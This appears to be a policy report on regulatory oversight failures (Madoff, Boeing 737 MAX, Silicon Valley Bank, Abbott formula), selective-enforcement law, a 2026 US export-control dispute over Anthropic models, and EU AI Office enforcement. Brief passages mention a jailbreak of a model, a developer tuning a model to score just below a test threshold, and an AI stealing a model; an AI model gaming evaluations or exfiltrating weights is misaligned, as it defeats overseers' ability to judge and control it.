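Madoff ran a Ponzi scheme, paying existing clients with money from new ones, until he confessed in December 2008. The SEC's inspector general told the Senate that the agency had received six substantive complaints about him since 1992 (Kotz, 2009, *Written Testimony of H. David Kotz*). It had carried out three examinations and two investigations related to his advisory business, but staff never confirmed with an independent third party that he had made the trades he reported to clients.

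In 1992 the SEC suspected one of Madoff's associates of running a Ponzi scheme and learned that Madoff managed all of the associate's investments. Staff made sure the associate's customers got their money back, but did not ask whether Madoff had taken it from other clients. They also wanted records from the Depository Trust Company, which tracks who holds which securities, but got them from Madoff instead.

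Two SEC offices examined Madoff in 2004 and 2005, and neither knew about the other's examination until Madoff mentioned it. The complaints questioned whether he was trading at all, but both teams looked mainly for front-running (trading ahead of customers' orders). The Washington team chose that focus because it was their area of expertise, according to the SEC Office of Inspector General's *Review and Analysis of OCIE Examinations of Bernard L. Madoff Investment Securities* (2009). Neither team asked for help from the SEC's investment adviser examiners, who would have known to check the returns and confirm that the assets existed. Madoff told examiners that he had no advisory clients, then four, then "closer to 15", and they still relied on his explanations.

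Staff came close to the evidence they needed several times. The Washington team drafted a request to the National Association of Securities Dealers, an industry regulator, for trading data, but never sent it because they thought the data would take too long to review. The other team asked Barclays, a bank that Madoff said handled his trades, and learned that his account there showed no recent activity. Investigators later asked the industry regulator whether Madoff held any options on a certain date, and it said he held none. Nobody followed up on either answer. The ABA Journal reports that when Madoff gave investigators his Depository Trust account number in 2006, he expected them to call the company and expose him the following Monday.

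The inspector general's consultants later obtained the missing data for a few days in March 2005. For 14 stocks, they compared the trades shown on the account statements of one group of Madoff's client funds with the trades his whole firm had reported. The funds' supposed trades exceeded the firm's total for every stock on every day. This evidence is unusually strong for an inquiry because the consultants carried out the check that the examiners had skipped.

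Staff relied on Madoff's word each time, so more examinations of the same kind would have added little. By contrast, five independent attempts, each with a 30 percent chance of finding the fraud, would have had an 83 percent chance of at least one success.

The examinations helped Madoff, who cited them to reassure hesitant investors. Several private firms with no power to demand documents had decided against investing with him because of the same warning signs that the SEC dismissed. Kotz found no evidence that personal connections or interference by senior officials had influenced the SEC's work.

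### Boeing employees acting for the FAA

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify an aircraft design before US airlines can fly it. The agency delegates part of this work to the manufacturer's employees, who act on the agency's behalf while the company pays them. The FAA certified the first 737 MAX on March 8, 2017, according to the House Transportation Committee's *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020). Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020).

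In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS pushed the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading. Good Morning America reports that the committee's staff concluded Boeing failed to classify MCAS as safety-critical and played down its novelty to avoid closer FAA scrutiny and extra pilot training. Novelty mattered because the MAX was the 12th model derived from the original 737, and the FAA was amending an existing certificate instead of assessing a completely new aircraft.

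The FAA therefore could not fully judge for itself which parts of the design deserved attention. Boeing's own classification determined how closely the agency looked, much as OSHA chooses workplaces to inspect using injury rates that employers report themselves. The FAA still had some expertise, but the committee also found that it had sometimes overruled its own technical experts, according to Plane & Pilot.

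The House Transportation Committee published its final report in September 2020, after an 18-month investigation. It blamed faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by the company's managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" (*After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report*, 2020). The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, so its findings were not bipartisan. Stephen Dickson, then head of the FAA, had told the committee that the certification system was not broken, though he conceded that it could improve.

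Peter DeFazio, the committee's chair, said that Boeing and the FAA had both concluded that the certification complied with the rules, and "the problem was it was compliant and people died" (AirlineGeeks, *U.S. House Condemns Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX Disasters*). If it did comply, independent inspectors who checked only whether Boeing had followed the rules might also have approved the aircraft.

Boeing's employees had a conflict of interest similar to that of the auditors in Gujarat whom polluting plants chose and paid. An aviation regulator would struggle to find outsiders who know a new aircraft as well as its designers. But it could copy the re-checks from the Gujarat experiment by having its own engineers repeat a sample of the delegated work, including decisions about what counts as safety-critical.

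### Silicon Valley Bank's 31 open findings

Silicon Valley Bank failed on March 10, 2023, after depositors rushed to withdraw their money. Seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve (2023) published a review of its supervision of the bank. It concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make the bank fix the ones they found.

| Date | What supervisors did |
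|---|---|
| 2018–2020 | Rated the bank's management "satisfactory" each year while noting weak risk management |
| November 2021 | Sent six findings on liquidity, the bank's ability to pay depositors on demand |
| May 2022 | Sent three urgent findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded management and announced a planned enforcement action |
| March 2023 | Were still finalizing the action when the bank failed |

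Until 2021 the bank was supervised under a program for smaller regional banks. Supervisors rated its liquidity "strong" and therefore examined it only lightly, typically with one person covering several subjects, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*. The lighter examinations made supervisors less likely to find evidence that the rating was wrong. A larger team with more specialists then took over, and its first liquidity examination found basic weaknesses in every area it covered. Some of these weaknesses were failures to meet guidance that applied to banks of any size, so the bank's growth does not fully explain why the earlier staff missed them.

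The new team was slow to act on what it found. It was reluctant to reverse a rating that was only seven months old without more examination work, and the bank's profits made the problems seem less urgent. In August 2022, supervisors lowered the liquidity rating, but only from "strong" to "satisfactory".

The Federal Reserve reports that staff also told the reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before acting. In 2021, staff told the bank to expect a memorandum of understanding, an informal enforcement action, about its computer systems, but dropped it because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of Federal Reserve supervisors fell 3 percent while the banking industry's assets grew 37 percent.

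When the bank failed, it had 31 open findings, about three times as many as its peers, according to the American Action Forum. Thirteen concerned computer systems and data security, and only seven concerned liquidity or interest rates, the risks that caused the failure. Testimony to the House Oversight Committee (2023) criticized supervisors for concentrating on processes and minor risks, and for not ranking their findings by importance. A bank with a long, unranked list can resolve many findings without fixing its most dangerous problem.

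In internal quality checks each year from 2019 to 2022, the Federal Reserve's Washington staff rated the San Francisco supervisors responsible for the bank "strong" or "effective". In 2022 they praised the team's "superior ability".

The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General (2023) also found that supervision had not kept pace with the bank's growth. But neither inquiry could test whether an earlier downgrade would have saved the bank. The Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023) acknowledges that the reviewers worked quickly and with hindsight.

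### Abbott's whistleblower

Abbott's plant in Sturgis, Michigan, made about 40 percent of the US formula supply of a company with about 40 percent of the market, or roughly a sixth of the country's formula. In February 2021 a whistleblower's lawyer sent the Labor Department a complaint about violations at the plant, and the department forwarded it to the FDA. The post of complaint coordinator was vacant, and an employee who was covering for it archived the email by mistake. The FDA found it more than 15 months later, after a press inquiry, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Food and Drug Administration’s Inspection and Recall Process Should Be Improved* (2024). (HHS is the Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA.)

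FDA investigators inspected Abbott's infant formula plant in September 2021. They found that it was not clean and that workers who handled formula did not wash their hands properly, but left Abbott to correct these and three other problems voluntarily. On the first day of the inspection, the FDA received a complaint about a baby who had consumed formula from the plant and was infected with Cronobacter, a bacterium that can kill infants. The staff who handled the complaint did not know about the inspection, so the investigators did not hear of the case until the inspection was over.

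The whistleblower complained again in October, by courier to seven FDA officials and by email to several others. District staff acknowledged the email, but the agency's most senior leaders did not receive the complaint until the following February. On December 30 the FDA told Abbott that it planned to inspect, then postponed the visit because of a COVID-19 outbreak at the plant. Investigators arrived on January 31, 2022, 102 days after the second complaint. They found Cronobacter in the plant, but not on surfaces that touched the formula. Abbott recalled products and stopped production in February, which worsened a national shortage.

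The FDA also did not know until September 2021 that Abbott's own tests had found Cronobacter in finished batches in September 2019 and June 2020. Abbott did not have to report the results because it had rejected the batches and not shipped them. In a review of its own response, the FDA (2022) found that its investigators received little training specific to infant formula and that it had too few people who knew the product, a shortage like the one among its drug investigators.

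Abbott could also predict when inspectors would come. The FDA scheduled inspections at 19 of 20 formula plants for the same two weeks every year from fiscal year 2019 to 2022. A former supervisor at Sturgis told Politico that the plant "basically turned into a movie set" before audits. The FDA canceled the 2020 inspection because of the pandemic, so the gap between inspections also played a part. But investigators visited in 2021 and did not stop production.

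The inquiry found that the FDA was slow but did not establish that its delay made anyone ill. The FDA knew of four infants who became ill after consuming formula from the plant, and two of them died. It found no genetic match between the bacteria in the plant and samples from sick infants. After the FDA objected, the HHS Office of Inspector General removed a statement that a faster response might have prevented these cases.

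### Four causes

The failures had four main causes, and most of the cases involved more than one.

| Cause | Madoff | Boeing | Silicon Valley Bank | Abbott |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing expertise | Teams had no specialists in investment advisers | Not the main problem | Few specialists until 2021 | Little training on formula |
| Missing independent data | Staff relied on Madoff's account of his trades | The FAA relied on Boeing's description of MCAS | Early supervisors relied on the bank's own risk reports | The FDA did not know about contaminated batches |
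| Delegation without checks | No | Boeing employees did FAA work | No | No |
| Findings without consequences | Staff did not pursue contradictions | The FAA sometimes overruled its experts | The bank failed before enforcement began | Abbott could correct problems voluntarily |

Missing expertise, missing data and unchecked delegation all make inspectors less likely to detect a problem, and failing to act on findings lowers the penalty a firm can expect. More frequent inspections are a poor remedy for any of these failures, because each new visit would have the same weakness.

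Hiring experts may not be enough either. The specialists at Silicon Valley Bank recognized its weaknesses 16 months before it failed but could not turn their findings into action in time. In the Madoff case, the most useful check required little expertise, since staff only had to ask an outside body whether the trades existed and take the answer seriously.

More staff might still have helped indirectly. The SEC team that never sent its data request said it lacked the time to review the answer, and the FDA lost the first Abbott complaint while employees with other duties were covering a vacant post. Poor procedures are therefore hard to separate from a shortage of staff.

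### Inspections that nobody investigates

Official inquiries cover only failures, so they leave out cases such as a bank that fixes its liquidity problem after a supervisor's letter and survives.

An inquiry that examines only failures can easily mistake a common practice for a cause. Suppose examiners skip third-party checks in 80 percent of all examinations. If the checks were useless, about 80 percent of the frauds they miss would still involve a skipped check. To learn whether checks matter, an inquiry has to compare failed examinations with successful ones, or carry out the missing check itself, as the consultants did with Madoff's trades. No similar test was possible for Silicon Valley Bank.

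Warning signs are also easier to recognize afterwards. Investigators who know that Madoff was a fraud can pick out the six complaints that mattered, but SEC staff had to find them among tips about many other firms. Regulators therefore need a way to rank tips, though this difficulty does not excuse ignoring a complaint with about 30 specific warning signs. An inquiry into one failure also provides little evidence of how many false alarms a more sensitive system would produce.

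Reforms also take up inspectors' time. The SEC's inspector general made 37 recommendations after the Madoff case, including more planning documents, sign-offs and second reviews. If these recommendations made each examination take 25% longer, the same staff could complete 20% fewer examinations.

### After the reforms

By April 2026 the HHS Office of Inspector General had closed eight of its nine recommendations to the FDA, leaving open only the one on procedures for ordering a formula recall. The FDA also created a group of investigators who work only on infant formula and other critical foods, according to Fortune (2024). But closing a recommendation does not always mean the underlying problem is fixed. One of the eight was only that the FDA keep seeking the power to make companies report contaminated batches they had not shipped, so the inspector general could close it without Congress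 granting that power.

The SEC's examination office accepted all 37 recommendations in 2009, including one that examiners verify a sample of transactions with an independent third party. It also began training more than 300 staff as fraud examiners. But in 2024 the SEC's inspector general criticized waivers of asset verification. Because of these waivers, examiners of broker-dealers were often skipping a check that could have exposed Madoff.

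## Court rulings and case records: when selective enforcement becomes unfair or political

A regulator that is free to choose its targets can spare a company with friends in government or pursue one that has criticized it. US courts place some limits on decisions to inspect a firm but rarely review decisions to leave one alone.

### Warrants and neutral plans

In September 1975 an OSHA inspector arrived at an electrical and plumbing business in Pocatello, Idaho. Nobody had complained about the business; its name had come up in the agency's selection process. The owner asked for a search warrant, and the inspector had none. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court ruled 5–3 that OSHA needs a warrant when an employer refuses entry.

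OSHA can get an inspection warrant more easily than the police can get a warrant in a criminal case. It must either show a judge specific evidence of a violation or show that it chose the workplace using a general inspection plan based on neutral criteria, such as how many people work in each industry in the area. OSHA's random batches meet this test well because no official picks the individual workplace.

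Injury records alone may not justify widening an inspection. After a worker was hurt at Mar-Jac Poultry's Georgia plant in 2016, OSHA tried to extend its inspection to other hazards because of injuries in the plant's logs. A federal appeals court refused to allow this in 2018, reasoning that the injuries showed the work was hazardous but not that the company had broken a rule. OSHA can therefore more safely use injury rates to build a neutral list of workplaces to inspect than to justify searching one employer.

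Courts allow inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries, such as mining and firearms sales. Even there, the law must limit when inspectors can come and what they can look at.

### Decisions not to enforce

Death row prisoners asked the FDA to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a purpose it had never approved. The agency declined. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court ruled that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. It reasoned that an agency has to weigh the strength of a case against its other priorities and its limited staff, and that judges are badly placed to do this. The Court added that an agency that takes no action is not using its power to coerce anyone.

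The presumption does not apply if Congress has told the agency when it must act. The Court also left open whether judges could step in if an agency abandoned its duties altogether. But a worker whose complaint OSHA ignores, or a company whose competitor the SEC never examines, will usually have no case.

### Why selective prosecution is hard to prove

A firm can argue that officials singled it out for an improper reason, but the evidence is seldom as clear as it was in *Yick Wo v. Hopkins* (1886). San Francisco had refused permits to about 200 Chinese laundry owners and granted them to all but one of about 80 non-Chinese applicants, and the Supreme Court overturned the resulting convictions.

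The modern test comes from *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), a criminal case. The defendants had to show that prosecutors had spared people of another race in similar circumstances and acted with a discriminatory purpose. Their lawyers reported that all 24 crack cocaine cases their office closed in 1991 involved Black defendants. The Court held that this did not even entitle them to see the prosecutors' files, because they had not identified anyone of another race whom the government could have prosecuted but did not.

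A company that OSHA fines after its owner criticizes the agency faces the same difficulty. It needs to find a similar employer whose violations OSHA knew about and did not fine, but OSHA publishes its citations and has no public list of the violations it let pass. Showing that the government knew a policy would fall mainly on one group is not enough to prove purpose either. In *Wayte v. United States* (1985), the government had prosecuted men for refusing to register for the draft only if they had reported themselves or been reported by others. Many were outspoken opponents of the draft, but the Court accepted the policy because the government had not chosen them for their opinions.

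Claims of retaliation for speech can succeed when an official has explicitly offered leniency in exchange for cutting ties with the speaker. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator had offered to overlook an insurer's unrelated violations if the insurer stopped doing business with gun groups. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that this conduct, if the allegations were true, violated the First Amendment.

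### The European rules

EU law requires regulators to treat comparable cases alike unless they have an objective reason not to. It also requires them to choose measures that go no further than necessary. Companies can challenge the European Commission's decisions before the Court of Justice of the European Union. Under the AI Act, the Court can cancel, reduce or increase a fine on a provider of general-purpose AI models.

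The Commission must state what it is looking for when it orders an inspection. In 2015 the Court annulled two orders to inspect the German railway company Deutsche Bahn because Commission officials had been briefed before an earlier inspection about a separate suspicion, which the order for that inspection did not mention, and had found documents about it.

EU courts also look more closely than American ones at decisions not to act. In competition law, the Commission can reject a complaint because it has more important cases, but since the 1992 ruling in *Automec II* it has had to give reasons that a court can check. However, the Court has held that a guilty company cannot use equal treatment to escape a penalty just because the Commission did not fine another company.

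### Do political connections protect firms?

Court cases show little about how often politics affects enforcement, so researchers have looked for patterns across many firms. *Corporate Lobbying and Fraud Detection* (Frank Yu and Xiaoyun Yu, 2011) examined large corporate frauds that came to light between 1998 and 2004. Regulators were 38 percent less likely to detect fraud at companies that lobbied, and those companies' frauds went undetected for 117 days longer. *Lobbying on Regulatory Enforcement Actions* (Thomas Lambert, 2019) found that US regulators were about 45 percent less likely to take action against banks that lobbied.

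Neither comparison is an experiment, and companies that lobby differ from those that do not. Lambert's evidence counts against one possible explanation, that companies that lobby are better run, because the lobbying banks were riskier and performed worse than other banks.

Political spending can influence a regulator without any exchange of favors. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer (2005) argue in *Flexing Muscle* that a regulator can tell from this spending which companies will fight back. In data on 63 US nuclear reactors, the plants of larger donors complied less and were inspected less. A regulator short of lawyers may avoid such companies without anyone asking it to.

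Enforcement also varies with local employment. *Enforcement of Pollution Regulations in a Declining Industry* (1991), by Mary Deily and Wayne Gray, found that regulators took fewer actions against steel mills that were likely to close or were major local employers. Juergen Jung and Michael Makowsky (2014) examined 1.6 million workplace safety inspections from 1990 to 2010. State inspectors reported fewer violations as local unemployment rose, while federal inspectors' reports varied less with unemployment. Any safety gain from slower production in a slump would affect what both kinds of inspector found, so it does not readily explain the difference.

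The best evidence on election timing comes from banking. *Elections, Political Competition and Bank Failure* (Wai-Man Liu and Phong Ngo, 2014) found that US banks were about 45 percent less likely to fail in the year before a governor's election. Those elections follow a fixed calendar, so weak banks cannot have influenced the dates. The effect was about twice as large where the governor's party also controlled both houses of the legislature. This suggests that officials delayed closures, but the finding may not apply to fines, which are much smaller events than bank failures.

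All these studies measure leniency toward the powerful. They don't help much in detecting a regulator that punishes a critic, because the regulator may do so only once.

### The case for discretion

Discretion also has benefits. In Gujarat, officials who knew something about the plants probably chose better targets than those picked at random. An agency that had to pursue every violation it found would spend much of its time on minor ones, such as missing signatures, and take longer to deal with dangerous plants.

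Leniency can also serve the public. A regulator that gives a failing steel mill more time to install filters may be protecting a town's jobs rather than favoring the mill's owner, and the decision looks the same in enforcement data either way. Written rules also cannot anticipate every danger, so an official who discovers a serious new one may have to act before criteria exist. The US government made roughly this argument in defense of its actions in June 2026.

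### The June 2026 export controls

The government was already in a dispute with Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Anthropic had refused to let the military use them for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government put the company on a national security blacklist, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). In March, federal judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures. She wrote that the stated reasons appeared to be "pretextual" and the real motive "unlawful retaliation" (quoted in Breaking Defense's *Judge grants Anthropic preliminary injunction but Pentagon CTO says ban still stands*).

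On June 2 President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which developers could give the government up to 30 days of access to their most capable models before release. The order expressly does not create a mandatory licensing scheme. A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a restricted version of its more powerful Mythos 5.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company would need an export license before any foreign national, including its own employees, could use either model anywhere in the world. It had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Because Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, it switched off both models for everyone.

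Lutnick used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a license requirement on one company without the public consultation that a new rule needs. According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the Commerce Department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

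On June 26, Anthropic's competitor OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default" (RANE, 2026). The government first let selected "trusted partners" use Anthropic's Mythos 5 again, then lifted its controls on Anthropic on June 30. Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 on July 1. The government approved a broad release of GPT-5.6 on July 8.

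### The stated reasons and the objections

Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. Officials worried that a *jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards, might let ordinary users find software flaws to attack. David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, said that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. According to Sacks, as Rozenshtein relates, officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and the company refused.

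Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor, known flaws, which other companies' public models could find without a jailbreak. It added that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position.

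A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. If so, officials reversed their decision within days. That could be a reasonable response to new evidence or a sign that the approval had meant little.

The legal basis was also uncertain. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick cited a regulation about military intelligence users from certain countries, yet restricted foreign nationals of every country. It also casts doubt on whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export, because the model never leaves the company's servers. Rozenshtein considered the legal authority at least plausible, depending on how much the order covered.

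Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not have to, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments do review ordinary license applications. Asked what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that the bureau had "tools at our disposal". Critics took this as confirmation that the framework was not really voluntary. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that a president could use such a system to delay one company's model while approving a rival's, but does not allege that this happened. The center, a left-leaning research group, also concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate.

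### What the record leaves open about motive

Several facts are consistent with retaliation. The government was already fighting Anthropic in court and reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to expel the company from the Pentagon. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* concluded that this history made it hard to tell a safety measure from an attempt to crush a disliked company.

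Other facts suggest that the government did not single out Anthropic. The warning reportedly came from one of Anthropic's own investors. The government also restricted OpenAI's release two weeks later, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic after 18 days of talks. But the OpenAI restriction is not conclusive, since officials who had singled out Anthropic might then have wanted to appear consistent.

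Judge Lin's finding does not settle the question either, because she was ruling at an early stage on a different decision, made mainly by a different department. Under the *Armstrong* test, Anthropic would need to identify a similar model that the government knew was equally dangerous and left alone. Anthropic named OpenAI's older GPT-5.5, which it said could find the same flaws. The government could answer that Fable 5 was more capable overall. Outsiders cannot judge between these positions because the published documents do not include the risk assessment Kessler referred to, or show whether officials tried a comparable jailbreak on other companies' models.

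### A framework that outsiders cannot read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by early August but did not publish it. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, sued for the records. Its *Complaint* (2026) quotes an official who conceded that the framework was unclassified but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Officials did brief a handful of technology firms. People in the industry told Semafor that other firms may stay out of the reviews because they know too little about them.

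On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, which run to 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) lists them: the seven-page framework, a draft executive order that the government cites as covering its legal authority, and 28 messages to AI companies naming the partners cleared for early access to a model. The government argued that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security" and that the names came from confidential customer lists.

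Some of this secrecy is easy to defend. Published details of a jailbreak would help attackers, and a developer that knew the exact test for a "covered" model might train its model to score just below the threshold. But Protect Democracy had asked for the procedure, the participants and the criteria for granting access, not the classified tests or thresholds. An excluded company would need that information to find out whether officials had treated it like other companies.

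### Safeguards against improper selection

Published criteria give outsiders a standard to compare a decision with. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggested that the Commerce Department could end speculation about its motives by explaining the threat, what a company must do to remove it, and whether other models might face the same restrictions.

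**Choosing some inspections at random** protects firms even in a very small industry. Suppose a regulator examines one of five developers in depth each year, chosen by lottery. A particular developer has a 1 in 125 chance of being drawn three years in a row, so such a run would be a good reason to check the lottery. If officials had picked the same developer three times by judgment, they could probably justify each choice. A lottery doesn't help in an emergency, when the regulator is responding to a specific warning.

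Written reasons are most useful if officials record them before acting, because officials can easily find a respectable reason afterwards. Officials should also explain why they are treating the firm differently from its closest competitors. Anthropic said the June letter gave no specific details of the security concern, which gave the company little to respond to.

**Independent review** can come before an inspection, as with an OSHA warrant. If waiting would be dangerous, the regulator could act first and defend its decision to a judge within days. An ordinary lawsuit is too slow for such urgent cases. Another company sued over the controls on June 23, and the government lifted them a week later. The Center for American Progress proposes giving the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Congress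 would have to write much of this into law, since a later president can undo an executive order.

**Disclosing whom the regulator chose not to pursue** is the rarest safeguard and deals most directly with the problem in *Armstrong*. The US Justice Department already publishes some decisions not to prosecute companies that reported their own foreign bribery. An AI regulator could report how many models it had tested for a given weakness, how many had it, and what it did about each. Naming the companies might harm firms that had done nothing wrong or show attackers where to look. The regulator could leave names out of the public report and give the full list to an inspector general or a court to check whether a penalized company had been the worst case.

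## The record so far of public bodies that oversee AI

The EU's AI Office has far stronger legal powers over AI developers than its counterparts in Britain and the United States. It has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026, a year after the rules took effect. So far it has publicly used only the mildest of its powers, requesting information. As of December 6, the European Commission, which the Office is part of, had announced no model evaluations or fines.

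### From a letter to a fine

A case normally begins with a request for information. Under *Article 91* of the Act, the European Commission can demand the documents that a provider has to keep and anything else it needs to check compliance. The request must set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. A provider may leave the reply to its lawyers but remains responsible for what they send.

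If the answers are not enough to judge compliance, the Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, especially after an alert from its scientific advisers. In both cases it must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*. Unlike an FDA investigator, who can start by inspecting the plant, the Office therefore has to start a routine compliance check by requesting information.

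Once an evaluation begins, the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since August 10, allows evaluators to ask for the model's weights, its source code and access to the computers it runs on. They can have every level of access that the developer's own employees have, and more. They can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what they do. This partly serves the purpose of an unannounced inspection, because a developer that cannot see the tests will find it harder to prepare the model for them. But neither article gives the Commission a right to search offices or question engineers, so it could miss lapses that leave no trace in the model.

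The Office can then require changes. Christoph explains in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that the Commission can order a provider to comply, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make legally binding. In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it has made a preliminary finding of a violation.

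The European Commission's *Article 101* sets the maximum fine for providers that break the rules intentionally or through negligence at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to a provider that withholds information, gives misleading answers, refuses access to a model or ignores a required measure. Article 101 does not contain the lower maximum of 1 percent that Christoph gives for withholding information or access. The 7 percent that appears in some news reports applies to uses of AI that the Act bans.

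Applying the same maximum fine to hiding evidence as to the violation itself matters for deterrence. Suppose a company with a turnover of €10 billion has documents that prove a serious violation. If the maximum fine were €100 million for hiding them and €300 million for the violation, the company could save money by hiding them. Under the actual rule, the fine for hiding them can be as high as the fine for the violation.

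Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. It must act within five years of the end of the violation. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made, including those under the code of practice, a voluntary document on how to comply with the Act.

These steps resemble Ayres and Braithwaite's enforcement pyramid, with withdrawal of the model near the top. Developers may doubt that the Commission would go that far, since European companies and public services would lose access to the model.

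### Counting the staff

Reports of the AI Office's size vary because they count different groups.

| Date | Staff | Group counted |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | Whole office |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Whole office |
| June 2026 | More than 40 | AI safety unit |
| July 2026 | 36 | Unit that evaluates advanced models |
| July 2026 | 71 | Safety unit plus the regulation and compliance unit |
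| 2027 | About 40 more | New posts expected across those two units |

Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, gave the figures for June in a reply to the European Parliament, which Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The figure of 36 comes from Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026), and the last two rows come from Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

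About half of the Office therefore works on enforcement, while much of the rest works on areas such as research and innovation policy. The figures of 36 and "more than 40" probably refer to the same unit. Some people may have left between June and July, or only one count may include temporary staff. Either way, the two enforcement units are similar in size, and the new posts would bring them to about 110 people if nobody left.

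The AI Office's work is growing. As well as general-purpose models, it now supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, and AI systems built into very large online platforms and search engines.

### Why the Office struggles to hire

The EU AI Office has grown more slowly than it planned. In autumn 2025 it intended to recruit 35 people by the end of the year, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. That would have brought its staff to about 160, but in June 2026 it had just over 140.

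Pay is one obstacle to hiring. The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, on which its staff pay little tax, while technical workers at the leading AI companies can easily earn more than $1 million. Staff must also be EU citizens, and the Office faces political pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Hiring takes several months, so some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. At least two staff left for the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025.

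Senior posts were especially hard to fill. Applications to be the Office's lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the Commission announced the appointment of Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor, about a year and a half later. For most of that time, the Office was preparing to evaluate models without a lead scientific adviser.

### Sixty outside experts

The European Commission can get around some of these limits through its scientific panel of 60 independent experts, whom it appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office on which models pose systemic risks and how to test them. The Commission limited each country to three members but did not require EU citizenship, so the panel includes Yoshua Bengio of Canada and Miles Brundage of the United States.

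The panel can also prompt enforcement. If a simple majority votes to issue an alert about a model, the Office can respond with an information request, an evaluation or required measures, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*. With the support of a third of its members, the panel can ask the Commission to request information the panel needs for its work. These powers let people outside the Commission raise a danger that officials have overlooked or would rather not pursue.

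Most of the 60 advisers have jobs at universities or other organizations, so they are not equivalent to 60 employees. Their independence can also be a problem. When the Commission appoints an expert to evaluate a model, it must consider whether the expert has had a contract with that provider or another in at least the previous twelve months. Much of the world's experience of testing frontier models comes from working with their developers. One panel member, Marius Hobbhahn, leads Apollo Research, which has tested models for several developers. The Commission may sometimes have to choose between an evaluator with recent experience and one with no recent ties to developers.

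### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect. The date comes from *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers. Journalists reported the requests two days later. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that, according to a Commission spokesman, more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

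Those companies fell into two groups that got different questions, Virkkunen said in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. They had either failed to publish the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about copyright.

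The Commission sent the safety questions to some developers of the most advanced models, but Virkkunen did not say which developers. It asked how they prevent people or an AI from stealing a model, how they monitor a model's use after release, how much access they give outside testers, and what they do with the testers' recommendations.

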